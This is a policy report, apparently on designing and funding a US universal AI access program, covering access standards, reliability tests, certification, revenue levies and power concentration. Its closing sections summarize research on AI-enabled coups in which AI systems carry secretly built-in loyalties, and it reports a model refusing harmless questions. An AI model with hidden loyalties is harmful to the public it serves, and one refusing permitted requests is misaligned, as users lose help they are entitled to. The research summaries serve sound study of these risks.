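Congress already uses a relative standard for telephones, under which rural customers are supposed to get services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. For AI, it could guarantee access to a model within a set margin of the best one on sale.

If that distance is measured in points, the cost becomes very hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October index with 58. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 65. A rule that allowed a gap of five points would have raised the floor from 53 to 60 in 13 days. GPT-6.1 Sol met the old floor at $1.27 a task. Fable was the only model in the table that met the new one, and it cost 21 times as much. A cheaper model might soon have matched Fable, but a public program can't plan its budget around AI companies' release dates.

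A gap measured in time works better. The government could promise a model at least as good as the best one on general sale a year earlier. The price of a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly, and ordinary users may lose little by waiting. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that most people wouldn't notice any improvement from Opus 5.5 to Fable "for a thousand household uses", but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks.

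To enforce the rule, officials would test each candidate and last year's best model on the same new questions. They would have to arrange continued access to the older model, because companies retire their models. They would also need to define "general sale". If the definition excludes models that only selected partners can use, a company could keep the standard down by restricting its best models to those partners. Including such models would mean the government had promised something that nobody can buy.

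### An allowance of tokens or computing

Tokens are a poor measure of how much work a model gets done, though they are easy to count and a fixed allowance is easy to explain. Ember and Haiku have the same prices for new input and output, yet a task on Haiku costs almost three times as much as on Ember. This is because Haiku generates roughly three times as many tokens and has a higher price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse at a discount.

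Fable generated 275 million tokens to complete the index, while the median model in the comparison generated 72.8 million. An output-token allowance that covers 20 tasks on a typical model would therefore cover about five on Fable. If newer models reason at greater length, the same allowance will cover fewer tasks each year, even if the law doesn't change.

If the government pays by the token, a token allowance also rewards companies for offering long-winded models instead of concise ones. Paying for processor time would similarly reward inefficient software. Both measures can help limit a bill, but they don't guarantee that a person gets anything done.

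### A list of tasks

The European list of uses could be adapted to AI. The guarantee might be that a person can photograph a letter from a public office and get a correct explanation, complete a benefit application, draft a reply to an eviction notice, or get help with school mathematics in their own language.

To measure this, a testing body would collect several hundred real cases of each kind, remove personal details, keep the cases private, and ask caseworkers, lawyers or teachers to grade the results. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the tests in the index, already does something similar for programming. An AI agent changes a piece of software, and the grade depends on whether the software's maintainer would accept the change. An attempt that fails any essential check gets zero. For a benefit application, graders would ask whether the office could process the form as submitted.

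Companies would train their models to do well on the listed tasks, which is mostly good, provided the private cases are varied enough that memorizing a few forms doesn't help. A worse kind of gaming would happen while officials were writing the list, because each company would want its own specialty included.

A big budget advantage of a task list is that the obligation stays the same when a better, more expensive model appears. The cost of meeting it should fall as cheaper models become able to do the tasks, and rise only if someone adds a task. A task list also fits the legal need for a purpose that a court can apply, and the public can understand its limits more easily than an index score.

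The main weakness of a fixed standard is in disputes. A model that writes a competent reply to an eviction notice today will still do so in three years, but by then the landlord's attorney may have a much better model. For disputes, the testing body could add a standard that compares the subsidized model with the best one on sale. It might have each model write arguments for both sides of the same cases, and ask housing lawyers to judge the arguments without knowing which model wrote them.

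### Reliability

A task list also has to specify how often the model must succeed. People who depend on AI for official letters need it to be right nearly every time, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will be.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers built a test of this kind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 18 models 544 simple questions, in groups of four slight variations, and had each model answer every question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

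Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a group six times and makes one mistake. It gets 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%. But if we randomly pick four of its six answers to the question it missed once, the chance that all four are right is one third, so its consistency score for the group is 33%.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
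| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Fable, which leads the Intelligence Index, came ninth for consistency. The small, cheap models that would appeal to a public program did much worse. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so asking again would not have helped with those.

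These figures exaggerate how often models fail in daily life, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already gotten wrong. People also made mistakes, getting 90.8% right when they tried the original version of each question. Mistakes about images, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, so a program limited to text would have fewer errors. But many people would use the service by photographing a letter, and reading text in images was among the tasks the models did worst.

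Reliability also depends on the effort setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was consistently right on 67.6% of the groups at its highest setting and 35.3% at low effort. A company paid a fixed sum per user could save money by turning effort down, and each user would see only a few more mistakes. A reliability standard would need unannounced tests of the public service, like health inspections of restaurants.

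### A money voucher

A voucher for a fixed sum is easy to measure, and its cost doesn't rise when a model like Fable 5.2 is released, but what it buys varies. Five dollars covers 35 index tasks on Ember but less than a fifth of one on Fable. As prices fall, the voucher should pay for more of the same work each year, although it may buy less and less of whatever the best-equipped people use.

Providers could exploit a voucher system by steering people toward expensive models for simple questions, and users could sell their vouchers. In the telephone program, Congress banned schools, libraries and health care providers from reselling discounted services. A ban would be harder to enforce for AI, because users can run strangers' jobs on their own accounts and email them the results.

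The voucher amount would also need regular review. Officials could tie it to the cost of a standard set of tasks on the cheapest model that does them reliably. If Ember met that standard, 20 tasks would cost $2.80 a month at its price. If the price then halved, the government could cut the voucher to $1.40, or keep it at $2.80 and let people do 40 tasks. This is a political choice, and setting the amount by an automatic formula would only hide it.

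### Who should decide?

Congress is well placed to choose the purpose and the spending limit, since voters can hold its members responsible for both, but not the tests, which need updating more often than Congress updates its laws. Its definition of universal service dates from 1996, whereas Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index on 4 September to keep up with new models, and the index had reached version 5 by 27 October.

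An agency could revise the tests every year and hire people who understand them. But the companies it regulates would lobby it constantly and know more about their products than it does. A joint board would include a consumer representative and officials from the states, which run many of the benefit offices and courts where people need help. But boards are slow. Under the timetable for telephone service, the board's recommendation and the FCC's response took up to 15 months, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

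If nobody else sets the level, the provider will. Providers know the most about cost and performance, but they have reasons to economize, as OpenAI did when it halved the usage allowed on its $200 plan without changing the price.

Users with vouchers are good judges of whether an answer is clear or useful, but poor judges of reliability. If one model fails on 2% of tasks and another on 6%, and each person does 20 tasks a month, then after a month 29% of the people using the worse model will have had no failures, while 33% of those using the better one will have had at least one. Many people would draw the wrong conclusion even if they noticed every mistake, and a wrong explanation of a legal letter can be hard to notice.

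Dividing the decision would make sense. Congress could set the purpose and the budget, a board with state and consumer members could propose the tasks, and an agency could approve them and test how reliably services perform them. People could then choose among the services that pass. The agency would still have a great deal of power over which companies qualify.

### The power to certify

Frazier does not say who would certify the providers in his plan, or by what standard. The telephone fund also pays only approved companies. State regulators approve most of them, and the main conditions are that a company offer the supported services throughout an area and advertise them. In 1997 the FCC added a principle of competitive neutrality, which says that its rules should not unfairly favor one provider or technology over another.

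Neutrality is harder with AI than with telephone service because a phone company carries whatever its customers say, while a model composes the answer itself. Anyone who certifies models can therefore influence what millions of people read about elections, medicine or their legal rights. Some officials have already used public money to exert this kind of influence. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", terms that a later president could define quite differently.

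Universal service law already includes one content rule. Under section 254(h), schools with discounted internet access must filter obscene images, child pornography and, for minors, other harmful images. Adults can ask to have the filter turned off for research or another lawful purpose. The Supreme Court upheld similar conditions for libraries in 2003, but in 2001 it struck down a rule that stopped federally funded legal aid lawyers from challenging welfare laws. The legal aid case seems closer to a subsidized AI that helps people claim benefits, because a government would be tempted to fund a model that explains official decisions but doesn't help anyone contest them. It is unclear how courts would treat a model's answers, so the statute itself should forbid that restriction.

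Certification also has to cover refusals. In the Google test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although all the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, and a public program should do the same for lawful requests on its task list. The program could also require companies to publish how often their models refuse each kind of task, which would expose a model that refused to help when someone mentioned suing the government.

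Some refusals protect people, and few would want a public program to pay for help with breaking into computer systems. AI companies already separate some dangerous abilities from their general products. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes Fable as the model for general use and Mythos as the one for cybersecurity, at the same price. If the law guaranteed "the best model", someone could argue that everyone was entitled to Mythos. A guarantee based on tasks avoids this problem because officials can exclude the task of finding security flaws without lowering the standard for anything else.

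Restrictions on dangerous uses should apply to every model on sale, subsidized or not. Otherwise poorer people would get a more restricted AI than everyone else, and criminals could pay for the less restricted version. The program would also need a way to appeal account bans. Today, if one company wrongly suspects someone of misuse, that person can go to a competitor. If certified providers shared their lists of banned users, a single mistake could shut a person out of the whole public service.

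## Who would pay for universal AI access?

Giving each of about 260 million American adults $5 of AI a month would cost $15.6 billion a year, nearly twice what the whole Universal Service Fund spends. At $20 a month, about the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription, it would cost $62.4 billion.

A program for low-income households would cost much less. ITIF has proposed a $30 monthly broadband voucher for households with incomes up to 135% of the federal poverty line and for people in their first three months of unemployment insurance. The plan's $3.4 billion annual cost implies about 9.4 million households. If each has two adults, an AI allowance for the same households would cost $1.1 billion a year at $5 per adult a month, or $4.5 billion at $20.

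These figures assume that people spend the whole allowance. If only the 49% of adults who used chatbots in early 2026 did so, the universal $5 program would cost about $7.6 billion. Congress couldn't rely on that saving, because the program is supposed to increase the number of users. A low-income program would have to check incomes, and someone who earned a dollar over the limit would lose the whole allowance.

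### A levy on AI companies' revenue

Frazier suggests charging frontier model providers a percentage of their revenue once they pass a certain size. The rate needed can be roughly estimated from accounts that Anthropic disclosed because it plans to go public. The company had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), or $67.8 billion a year at that pace. A levy would also apply to OpenAI, Google and others, so the table includes a hypothetical base of $200 billion for the whole industry.

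| Program | Cost per year | Levy if Anthropic paid alone | Levy on a $200 billion base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 a month, low-income adults | $1.1 billion | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| $20 a month, low-income adults | $4.5 billion | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| $5 a month, all adults | $15.6 billion | 23% | 7.8% |
| $20 a month, all adults | $62.4 billion | 92% | 31% |

Anthropic sells to customers around the world. If Congress applied the charge only to American sales, and those were half the total, every rate in the table would double.

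The telephone fund's base is shrinking, while AI revenue has been growing too fast to plan around. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. A 1% levy on that revenue would have raised $11.6 million in the first half of 2025 and $163 million a year later. Growth then slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). ITIF warns that a charge on one industry exposes the fund to every downturn in that industry, and it lists AI among the sectors with uncertain future revenue.

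A fast-growing AI company may have no profits to tax. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A tax on its third-quarter profit would have raised nothing. A 7.8% levy on revenue would have cost the company $1.3 billion and, if it had absorbed the whole amount, more than tripled its loss.

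Companies would try to pass the levy on to customers. ITIF argues that customers always end up paying at least part of a charge like this, whoever sends the money to the government. That is generally right in the long run, but it may not hold while computing capacity is scarce. In the earlier example of 1,000 agent jobs a day at $16 each, a 10% levy would change neither the capacity nor what customers are willing to pay for it. The price would stay at $16, and the providers would keep $14.40. Over several years, lower returns would lead companies to build fewer data centers, and prices would rise.

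Many of the customers paying the levy would be businesses. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token use rather than subscriptions. An accounting firm that paid more for tokens would charge its clients more, including clients who never use AI. If a software company bought tokens and resold them inside its own product, the levy could also apply to the same tokens twice, which ITIF calls "tax pyramiding".

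A high levy would also encourage companies to find ways around it, as phone customers have done. A business could run an open-weight model on its own machines, which generates no AI revenue to report. A company that sold a $30 office subscription with AI included could attribute $25 of the price to the word processor. Frazier's size threshold would spare small companies, but it would also give their customers a reason to stay with them even when a larger company had a better model.

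The levy could even reduce the value of the allowance it pays for. If it raised AI prices by 10%, a $5 allowance would buy only what $4.55 buys now. Congress could prevent this by exempting subsidized use, but the rate on all other use would have to be slightly higher.

### Charging for tokens or computing power

A levy on tokens would be easy to calculate, but a flat charge would fall hardest on the cheapest models. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add $1.10 to the agent job used earlier in this report, which takes 2.2 million tokens. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the job's cost would rise 7%, from $16 to $17.10. On Luna it would nearly triple, from 64 cents to $1.74. The cost of a short Luna chat would nearly double. Companies would also owe the charge on free chats, which bring in no payment from users, so their easiest response would be to bring back limits on those chats.

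The base would also be hard to define. Each company decides how its models divide text into tokens, so a company could reduce its bill by using longer tokens. Total token use has been growing because agents use so many, but a more efficient generation of models could reverse that growth.

A charge on computing power would fall earlier in the AI supply chain. *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026) reports that former FCC officials and broadband advocates have discussed making cloud providers and hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, contribute to the telephone fund. An earlier proposal, described in TechRadar's *Millions of US households could benefit from cheaper broadband soon*, would charge large technology companies a fee on the business services they sell, such as cloud computing, digital advertising and AI infrastructure, supposedly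 at no added cost to consumers. That is hard to believe, because a supermarket that pays more for cloud computing has to recover the money somewhere, and most of its customers are consumers.

This base would be more stable than chatbot revenue because data centers are hard to hide or relabel, and companies sign long contracts for their capacity. Rijo reports that Anthropic alone has $895.4 billion in computing commitments. A 1% charge on them would raise about $9 billion over the life of the contracts.

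But a computing charge would discourage companies from building new capacity, and scarce capacity is one reason agents are expensive. Companies might also build more data centers in other countries and serve American users from there. Unless the law separated AI from other computing, hospitals that store records in the cloud would help pay for other people's AI access.

### Why Congress can't simply extend the phone charge

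Frazier's other suggestion is to use money the Universal Service Fund already collects, but there isn't enough for a universal program. Lifeline's entire budget of $0.92 billion would not cover even the $5 allowance for low-income adults. The High Cost program's $4.55 billion would just cover the $20 allowance, but rural phone and broadband companies would lose all the support they get from that program.

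Raising the existing charge would be worse. A universal $5 allowance would add $3.9 billion to the roughly $2.03 billion that the FCC needed for the last quarter of 2026. The contribution factor would rise from 42.0% to about 123%, so carriers would owe more than they charged for the calls. Many of the people still paying would probably be older, and older people use AI the least.

The law also prevents the FCC from charging AI companies instead. Congress required carriers that provide interstate telecommunications to pay, and it let the FCC add other providers of interstate telecommunications when the public interest requires it. The FCC used that power in 2006 to make internet phone companies pay. An AI company may buy a lot of telecommunications, but it sells answers and computing, so Congress would have to pass a new law to charge it.

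FCC chairs from both parties have accepted this limit. ITIF quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democrat, telling Congress in 2024 that charging companies that offer services over the internet would "require congressional action". Brendan Carr, the Republican who now leads the agency, wrote in 2021 that Congress should legislate. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

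Broadband is a closer case. Dine and Panjwani report that supporters of charging broadband companies think the FCC already has the authority to do it.

### The dispute over who else should contribute

Congress is already arguing about whether technology companies should help pay for broadband. USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, wants the next Congress to make technology companies contribute (Neenan, 2026, *USTelecom Wants Broadband Permitting Reform, Big Tech USF Contribution in Next Congress*). Its members would gain if the charges moved to other companies' customers.

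Supporters say that companies like Netflix and Google depend on networks that others built. Dine and Panjwani answer that these companies already invest in network equipment, and that people buy broadband largely for what they can find online. The supporters' argument is weaker still for AI text services, because text uses little network capacity. An hour of high-definition video uses roughly as much data as the text of a million short chatbot answers.

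Republicans disagree about whether technology companies should pay into the Universal Service Fund. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed a bill directing the FCC to study fees on companies such as Google and Netflix, including charges on digital advertising (Axios, 2021, *Republicans make moves on taxing Big Tech for broadband*). Carr had already proposed making such companies pay. But in September 2026 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former Republican chair of the House committee that oversees the FCC, wrote that when a program gets into trouble, Washington "just finds someone new to pay for it." She urged Congress to reject charges on both technology and broadband companies until it had overhauled the fund (Hearn, 2026, *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF's Future without Reforms*).

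Senator Ted Cruz, in a blueprint on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, objects that new funding would hide the fund's excessive charges and encourage more spending. *Citizen Outreach Among Dozens of Groups Urging Congress to Reject Broadband Taxes* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that dozens of conservative and free-market groups made a similar appeal to Congress in August. Their worry is reasonable, since people are less likely to notice a low rate on a huge base than a 48.3% charge on a small one, but a high rate hasn't forced Congress to fix the fund either.

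A bipartisan House and Senate working group has been trying to write a compromise. A congressional aide said on 9 October that it was making progress on draft legislation (Neenan, 2026, *USF Working Group ‘Getting Closer and Closer’ to Discussion Draft*). Six weeks later, Fox News reported that an unfiled draft by Senators Deb Fischer (Republican) and Ben Ray Luján (Democrat) would charge household and business broadband connections, raise the existing charge on cell phone lines and put no cap on spending (Miller, 2026, *Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills*). Fischer dismissed the report as gossip, and Luján's office said the group was still weighing its options.

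The $100 in that headline is probably a maximum. More than 100 million American households have broadband, so $100 a year from each would raise over $10 billion, which is more than the whole fund needs, even before businesses pay anything.

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Richard Hudson, one of the working group's leading Republicans in the House, lost his seat in November, so the group will need a new Republican partner there.

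Economists at the consulting firm Brattle favor charging broadband but not technology companies. Sanyal, in *Modernizing the Universal Service Fund*, estimated that this would cut a 34.5% contribution factor to between 3% and 4%. Without reform, Sanyal expected the factor to approach 50% by 2027, which has turned out to be almost exactly right. Brattle produced the study for INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include large technology companies that would avoid the charge. Still, the arithmetic holds up. Dine and Panjwani cite an FCC estimate that broadband revenue is about seven times the current base. Adding it would make the base eight times as large and reduce a 42% factor to about 5%.

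An AI program would use up much of that relief. With broadband included, adding the universal $5 allowance would raise the factor from about 5% to 15%. On a $70 internet bill, the charge would rise from $3.68 to about $10.70. A household with two adults would receive $10 of AI a month and pay about $7 more for its connection. Some poorer households might drop broadband because of the higher bill and lose their easiest way to use the AI.

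Dine and Panjwani want policymakers to work out what universal service needs before deciding whom to charge. They prefer a funding base that includes broadband, and suggest exempting low-income customers from the added fees. They also consider charges on cloud computing, advertising and activities some people consider harmful, such as online gambling and certain uses of AI. A charge meant to discourage AI use would conflict with the goal of expanding it. A charge on only particular harmful uses might make sense, but the program would lose revenue whenever those uses declined.

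### Free service, public shares and loans

Congress could instead require AI companies to serve some people free. Basic chat would be cheap to provide. Ten short exchanges a day with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost 24 cents a month per person, or about $750 million a year for all American adults. OpenAI already offers unlimited text chat, so the requirement would mainly prevent it from withdrawing that service. A weekly agent job on Sol would cost much more, about $8.3 billion a year for just 10 million people.

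If AI companies had a duty to serve some users for free, paying customers would cover the cost through higher prices. This would be a cross-subsidy like AT&T's, and competition could undo it in the same way if some sellers were exempt. A company could also meet the duty cheaply by giving free users its smallest model or making them wait. The duty would be easier to pass because its cost would never appear in the federal budget, but that would also make it harder to judge.

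A public stake in AI companies would give the government a share of their profits. The government did something somewhat similar in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had already awarded. Existing shareholders pay for such a stake if the government gets the shares for less than they are worth, and taxpayers pay if it buys them at the market price.

A government stake in AI companies raises no cash until the companies pay dividends or the government sells its shares. For a 10% stake to fund the universal $5 program, AI companies would have to pay $156 billion in dividends every year. The income would be unreliable, and the government would earn more when AI was expensive, which conflicts with the program's aim of making it cheap. If investors expected the government to keep taking shares for less than they were worth, they would also put less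 money into new companies.

Loans like the REA's could help a cooperative buy processors or build a small data center. Its members would repay the loan through their bills, and the public would cover only the interest subsidy and any defaults. But processors go out of date much faster than power lines.

| $1 million loan at 3% | Repaid over 25 years | Repaid over 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual payment | $57,400 | $218,400 |
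| Value of the subsidy if the market rate is 5% | $191,000 | $55,000 |

With a five-year loan, the cooperative must pay almost four times as much each year and receives less than a third of the subsidy. A longer loan would leave members paying for processors they had already replaced. Lending would also encourage cooperatives to buy more equipment than their members needed, as some did with nuclear plants in the 1970s. Loans could suit a group of libraries or small businesses with steady work for the machines, but they would do little for someone who can't afford the monthly bill.

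### General taxation and the risk of annual funding

The broadest tax base is the whole country's income, which ITIF prefers for the telephone fund. Americans report roughly $15 trillion of income a year, so a flat tax of about 0.1% would cover the universal $5 monthly allowance. Everyone would receive $60 of AI a year, for which someone with an income of $30,000 would pay about $30 and someone with $200,000 about $200. The tax would slightly discourage earning money, but it wouldn't affect which AI model or kind of internet service people choose.

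Funding is difficult to sustain. The Affordable Connectivity Program took $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, and up to $75 on tribal lands. In January 2024, it was expected to run out of money that spring. Members of both parties proposed another $7 billion, $1 billion more than the White House had requested, according to *US lawmakers propose $7 billion in funding to extend FCC internet discount* (2024), from Senator Welch's office. That would have paid for a $30 discount for about 19 million households for a year. Congress didn't approve it, and the program ended in 2024.

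Dine and Panjwani describe support for the program as almost unanimous, yet Congress did not pass a bill in time to keep it running. Its end is a serious warning about annual funding. Carr, who agrees with them on little else about the fund, also thinks appropriations are too unreliable for universal service. An AI allowance could end just as abruptly, and a shop owner who depended on an agent for her bookkeeping would then have to pay for it or do the work herself.

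ITIF recognizes the problem and suggests permanent funding like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote by Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But Congress can still reduce such funding, as it did in 2025 when it cut the bureau's funding cap by nearly half.

Because a low-income program is small, general taxation is the best way to pay for it, provided Congress approves the money in advance. A 0.6% levy on AI companies could raise the same $1.1 billion, but it would require a new collection system and lead to years of argument over what counts as AI revenue. Congress already approves money for veterans' medical care a year in advance. If it did the same for an AI allowance, people would have at least a year's warning before they lost it.

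## Would universal access keep power over AI from concentrating?

A public AI allowance would probably help people in ordinary disputes with landlords, insurers and employers. It would do much less to restrain the companies and governments that control the strongest models, because it would widen access to AI without changing who owns it. How much this limit matters depends on how AI would concentrate power, and researchers have described several ways that could happen.

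### Workers lose their bargaining power

In some oil-rich countries, the government gets most of its money from oil and has little reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that advanced AI will have a similar effect. Once machines do most of the valuable work, they argue, companies and governments will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, and workers who threaten to quit will have no leverage because employers won't need them.

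Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, but they expect more from cheap technology than from subsidies. They worry about an AI system that costs $20,000 a year, which a company would gladly pay to replace an employee but most individuals could not afford. In *The Intelligence Curse* they count on open-weight models to keep such prices from lasting. They also want people to run models on their own hardware and control their own data, much as the personal computer gave individuals a machine that only large organizations had owned. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI has so far moved in the opposite direction, toward bigger models in bigger data centers.

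An allowance would help workers as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone. Suppose an agent lets a bookkeeper handle 30 clients instead of ten. She gains if she is among the first to have one. If every bookkeeper gets the same agent and the number of clients doesn't change, two-thirds of them are no longer needed. Once a client's own agent can do the books, her allowance gives her no bargaining power, and $5 of tokens a month doesn't replace a salary. Drago and Laine accept that helping people work alongside AI is only a temporary solution. They want governments to prepare to share the profits of highly automated companies with the public.

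### Institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. People influence governments and markets partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and markets can't run without them. Suppose taxes on wages provide 80% of a government's revenue. A strike by a tenth of the workforce then costs it 8% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later replace most of the wage taxes, leaving them at 10% of revenue, the same strike costs it 1%. The government could wait out the strike, especially if AI also did the work of any striking officials.

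Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates, systems that would represent a person's interests faithfully and work fast enough to keep up with everyone else's AI. An AI allowance could help pay for one. But they warn that a government that becomes the main distributor of AI wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. The allowance would be a small example, since an official who could suspend it could pressure anyone who relied on it. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

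*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario and a similar one, and objects to their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. The political influence of retired people is another reason to doubt the theory. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Elections can therefore protect people whose labor nobody needs, though so far they have done so only in countries that still depend on other people's labor.

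### A small group takes control

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a faster route to concentrated power. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that obstacle. The danger is greatest if the systems obey a single leader, if someone has secretly built loyalties into them, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

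Davidson and his co-authors recommend strict rules for how governments and companies use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent bodies. The last proposal would give access to institutions, so that a legislature, for example, could use a comparable system to check what the executive's AI was doing. Giving millions of people ordinary chatbots would not provide that check, because they still couldn't observe the systems that mattered.

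Even official testers can lose access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, left Britain's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests. Giving every British household a token allowance would not have made up for the institute's exclusion.

Hadshar has since argued that power could concentrate without any coup. Qureshi quotes her doubt that checks and balances designed for "human speeds and human capability levels" will still work when leaders have vast AI workforces. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add a case in which universal access does not help at all. A developer could make its AI available to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

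### The case for access

Still, much of the power people experience comes through small disputes, where an allowance could make a real difference. Frazier notes that landlords usually have attorneys and tenants usually don't. He cites research in which having a lawyer reduced immigrants' chance of deportation by 35 percentage points, and a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75% of the time. Neither figure shows that chatbots help people win cases, because lawyers may choose clients with stronger claims, and answering a legal question is easier than gathering evidence and appearing before a judge. But many tenants have no help now, so even moderately good advice could be a large improvement.

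Bargaining provides better evidence. In December 2025 Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four runs of the same market. In two of them, everyone's agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

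These results support giving both sides equally capable models. If only the seller has Opus, the buyer pays $2.68 more. If both have it, the two effects almost cancel, and the price is about 23 cents higher than if both had Haiku. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, so the percentages may not apply to rents or wages. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer sales, where larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model affected the outcome more than the buyer's, so a good AI alone may not be enough to protect shoppers.

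People with weaker models may not know what they are losing. Anthropic asked participants to rate each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Haiku, the weaker model, averaged 4.06, and those made by Opus averaged 4.05. An allowance might therefore do little for parity if people had to find out for themselves which model bargained well.

Supporters can also argue that access makes people better citizens. A resident could have an AI read a 200-page planning application and write to the council before it votes, which until now mostly developers could afford to do. But the AI also chooses which pages to mention. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that AI systems that curate what people see and believe can weaken the public debate that makes collective decisions legitimate. The danger is greater if a government signs up the whole country with one service than if people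 use several competing ones.

An allowance that people can spend anywhere could support more competitors, because a new company would not have to persuade poor customers to pay. Much of the money would still reach the same few firms. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. If a new provider spends 60 cents of every public dollar on computing and rents from the big three in proportion to their share of capacity, at least 40 cents goes to them, and they pass part of it to Nvidia. More chatbot companies would give users a choice of prices, styles and rules, but would not loosen these firms' control over the computing capacity and chips that chatbots run on.

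Finally, a universal program would give the public a stake in the service. People who use a service every week are more likely to object if a company or government tries to take it away. Electric cooperatives benefited from this, as their members became a lasting lobby for rural power. But the Affordable Connectivity Program ended in 2024 even though millions of households were using it. A public stake therefore helps only if people can turn it into votes in time.

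### A small budget against a large one

A floor raises the minimum that people have but does not limit the maximum. Suppose a tenant has $5 worth of AI to fight an eviction and her landlord has $500. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both Mythos 5.2 and its general-use version, Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the agent job used in earlier examples would cost $24, so the landlord could buy 20 of them and the tenant could not buy one. She could, however, run seven on GPT-5.6 Luna.

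How much this hurts her depends on what the extra spending achieves. The table compares two invented rules for dividing influence over a case. Under the first, each side's influence is its share of the total spending. Under the second, AI help quickly reaches a limit. The first $5 provides half of all the help that AI could possibly give, and $500 provides 99%. (The formula is spending ÷ (spending + $5), and each side's influence is its share of the combined help.)

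| Tenant's budget, against $500 | Her influence if every dollar counts equally | Her influence if extra help soon runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 1% | 34% |
| $20 | 4% | 45% |
| $100 | 17% | 49% |

If the landlord doubles his budget to $1,000, the tenant with $5 falls to 0.5% under the first rule but only to 33% under the second. A floor is therefore nearly useless under the first rule and very valuable under the second.

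In a footnote to *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine consider whether richer users will always overpower everyone else with better AI. They know of no general argument either way. More intelligence helps a lot in races such as financial trading, and much less where the outcome depends on a particular fact. An eviction case is often closer to the second kind. If the landlord served the notice on the wrong date, one competent reading will find the mistake, and the landlord can't change the date even with 20 AI agents.

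*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI bargaining, found that unsafe agreements were concentrated among weaker models. Guaranteeing everyone a reasonably capable model might therefore prevent the worst deals, even if richer users kept an advantage. The study also found that models from different companies divided the gains very differently, sometimes regardless of which model was more capable.

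But landlords can spread the cost of AI over many apartments. A company with 500 apartments could spend $50,000, or only $100 per apartment, on a system that drafts notices and predicts which tenants will give up. Tenants could do the same if the program let them pool their allowances. A thousand tenants with $5 a month each would have $5,000 a month, enough for a tenants' association to build a shared defense and look for mistakes that the landlord repeats. Frazier proposes individual allowances, but letting tenants pool them would probably help more than doubling them.

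### Using AI without controlling it

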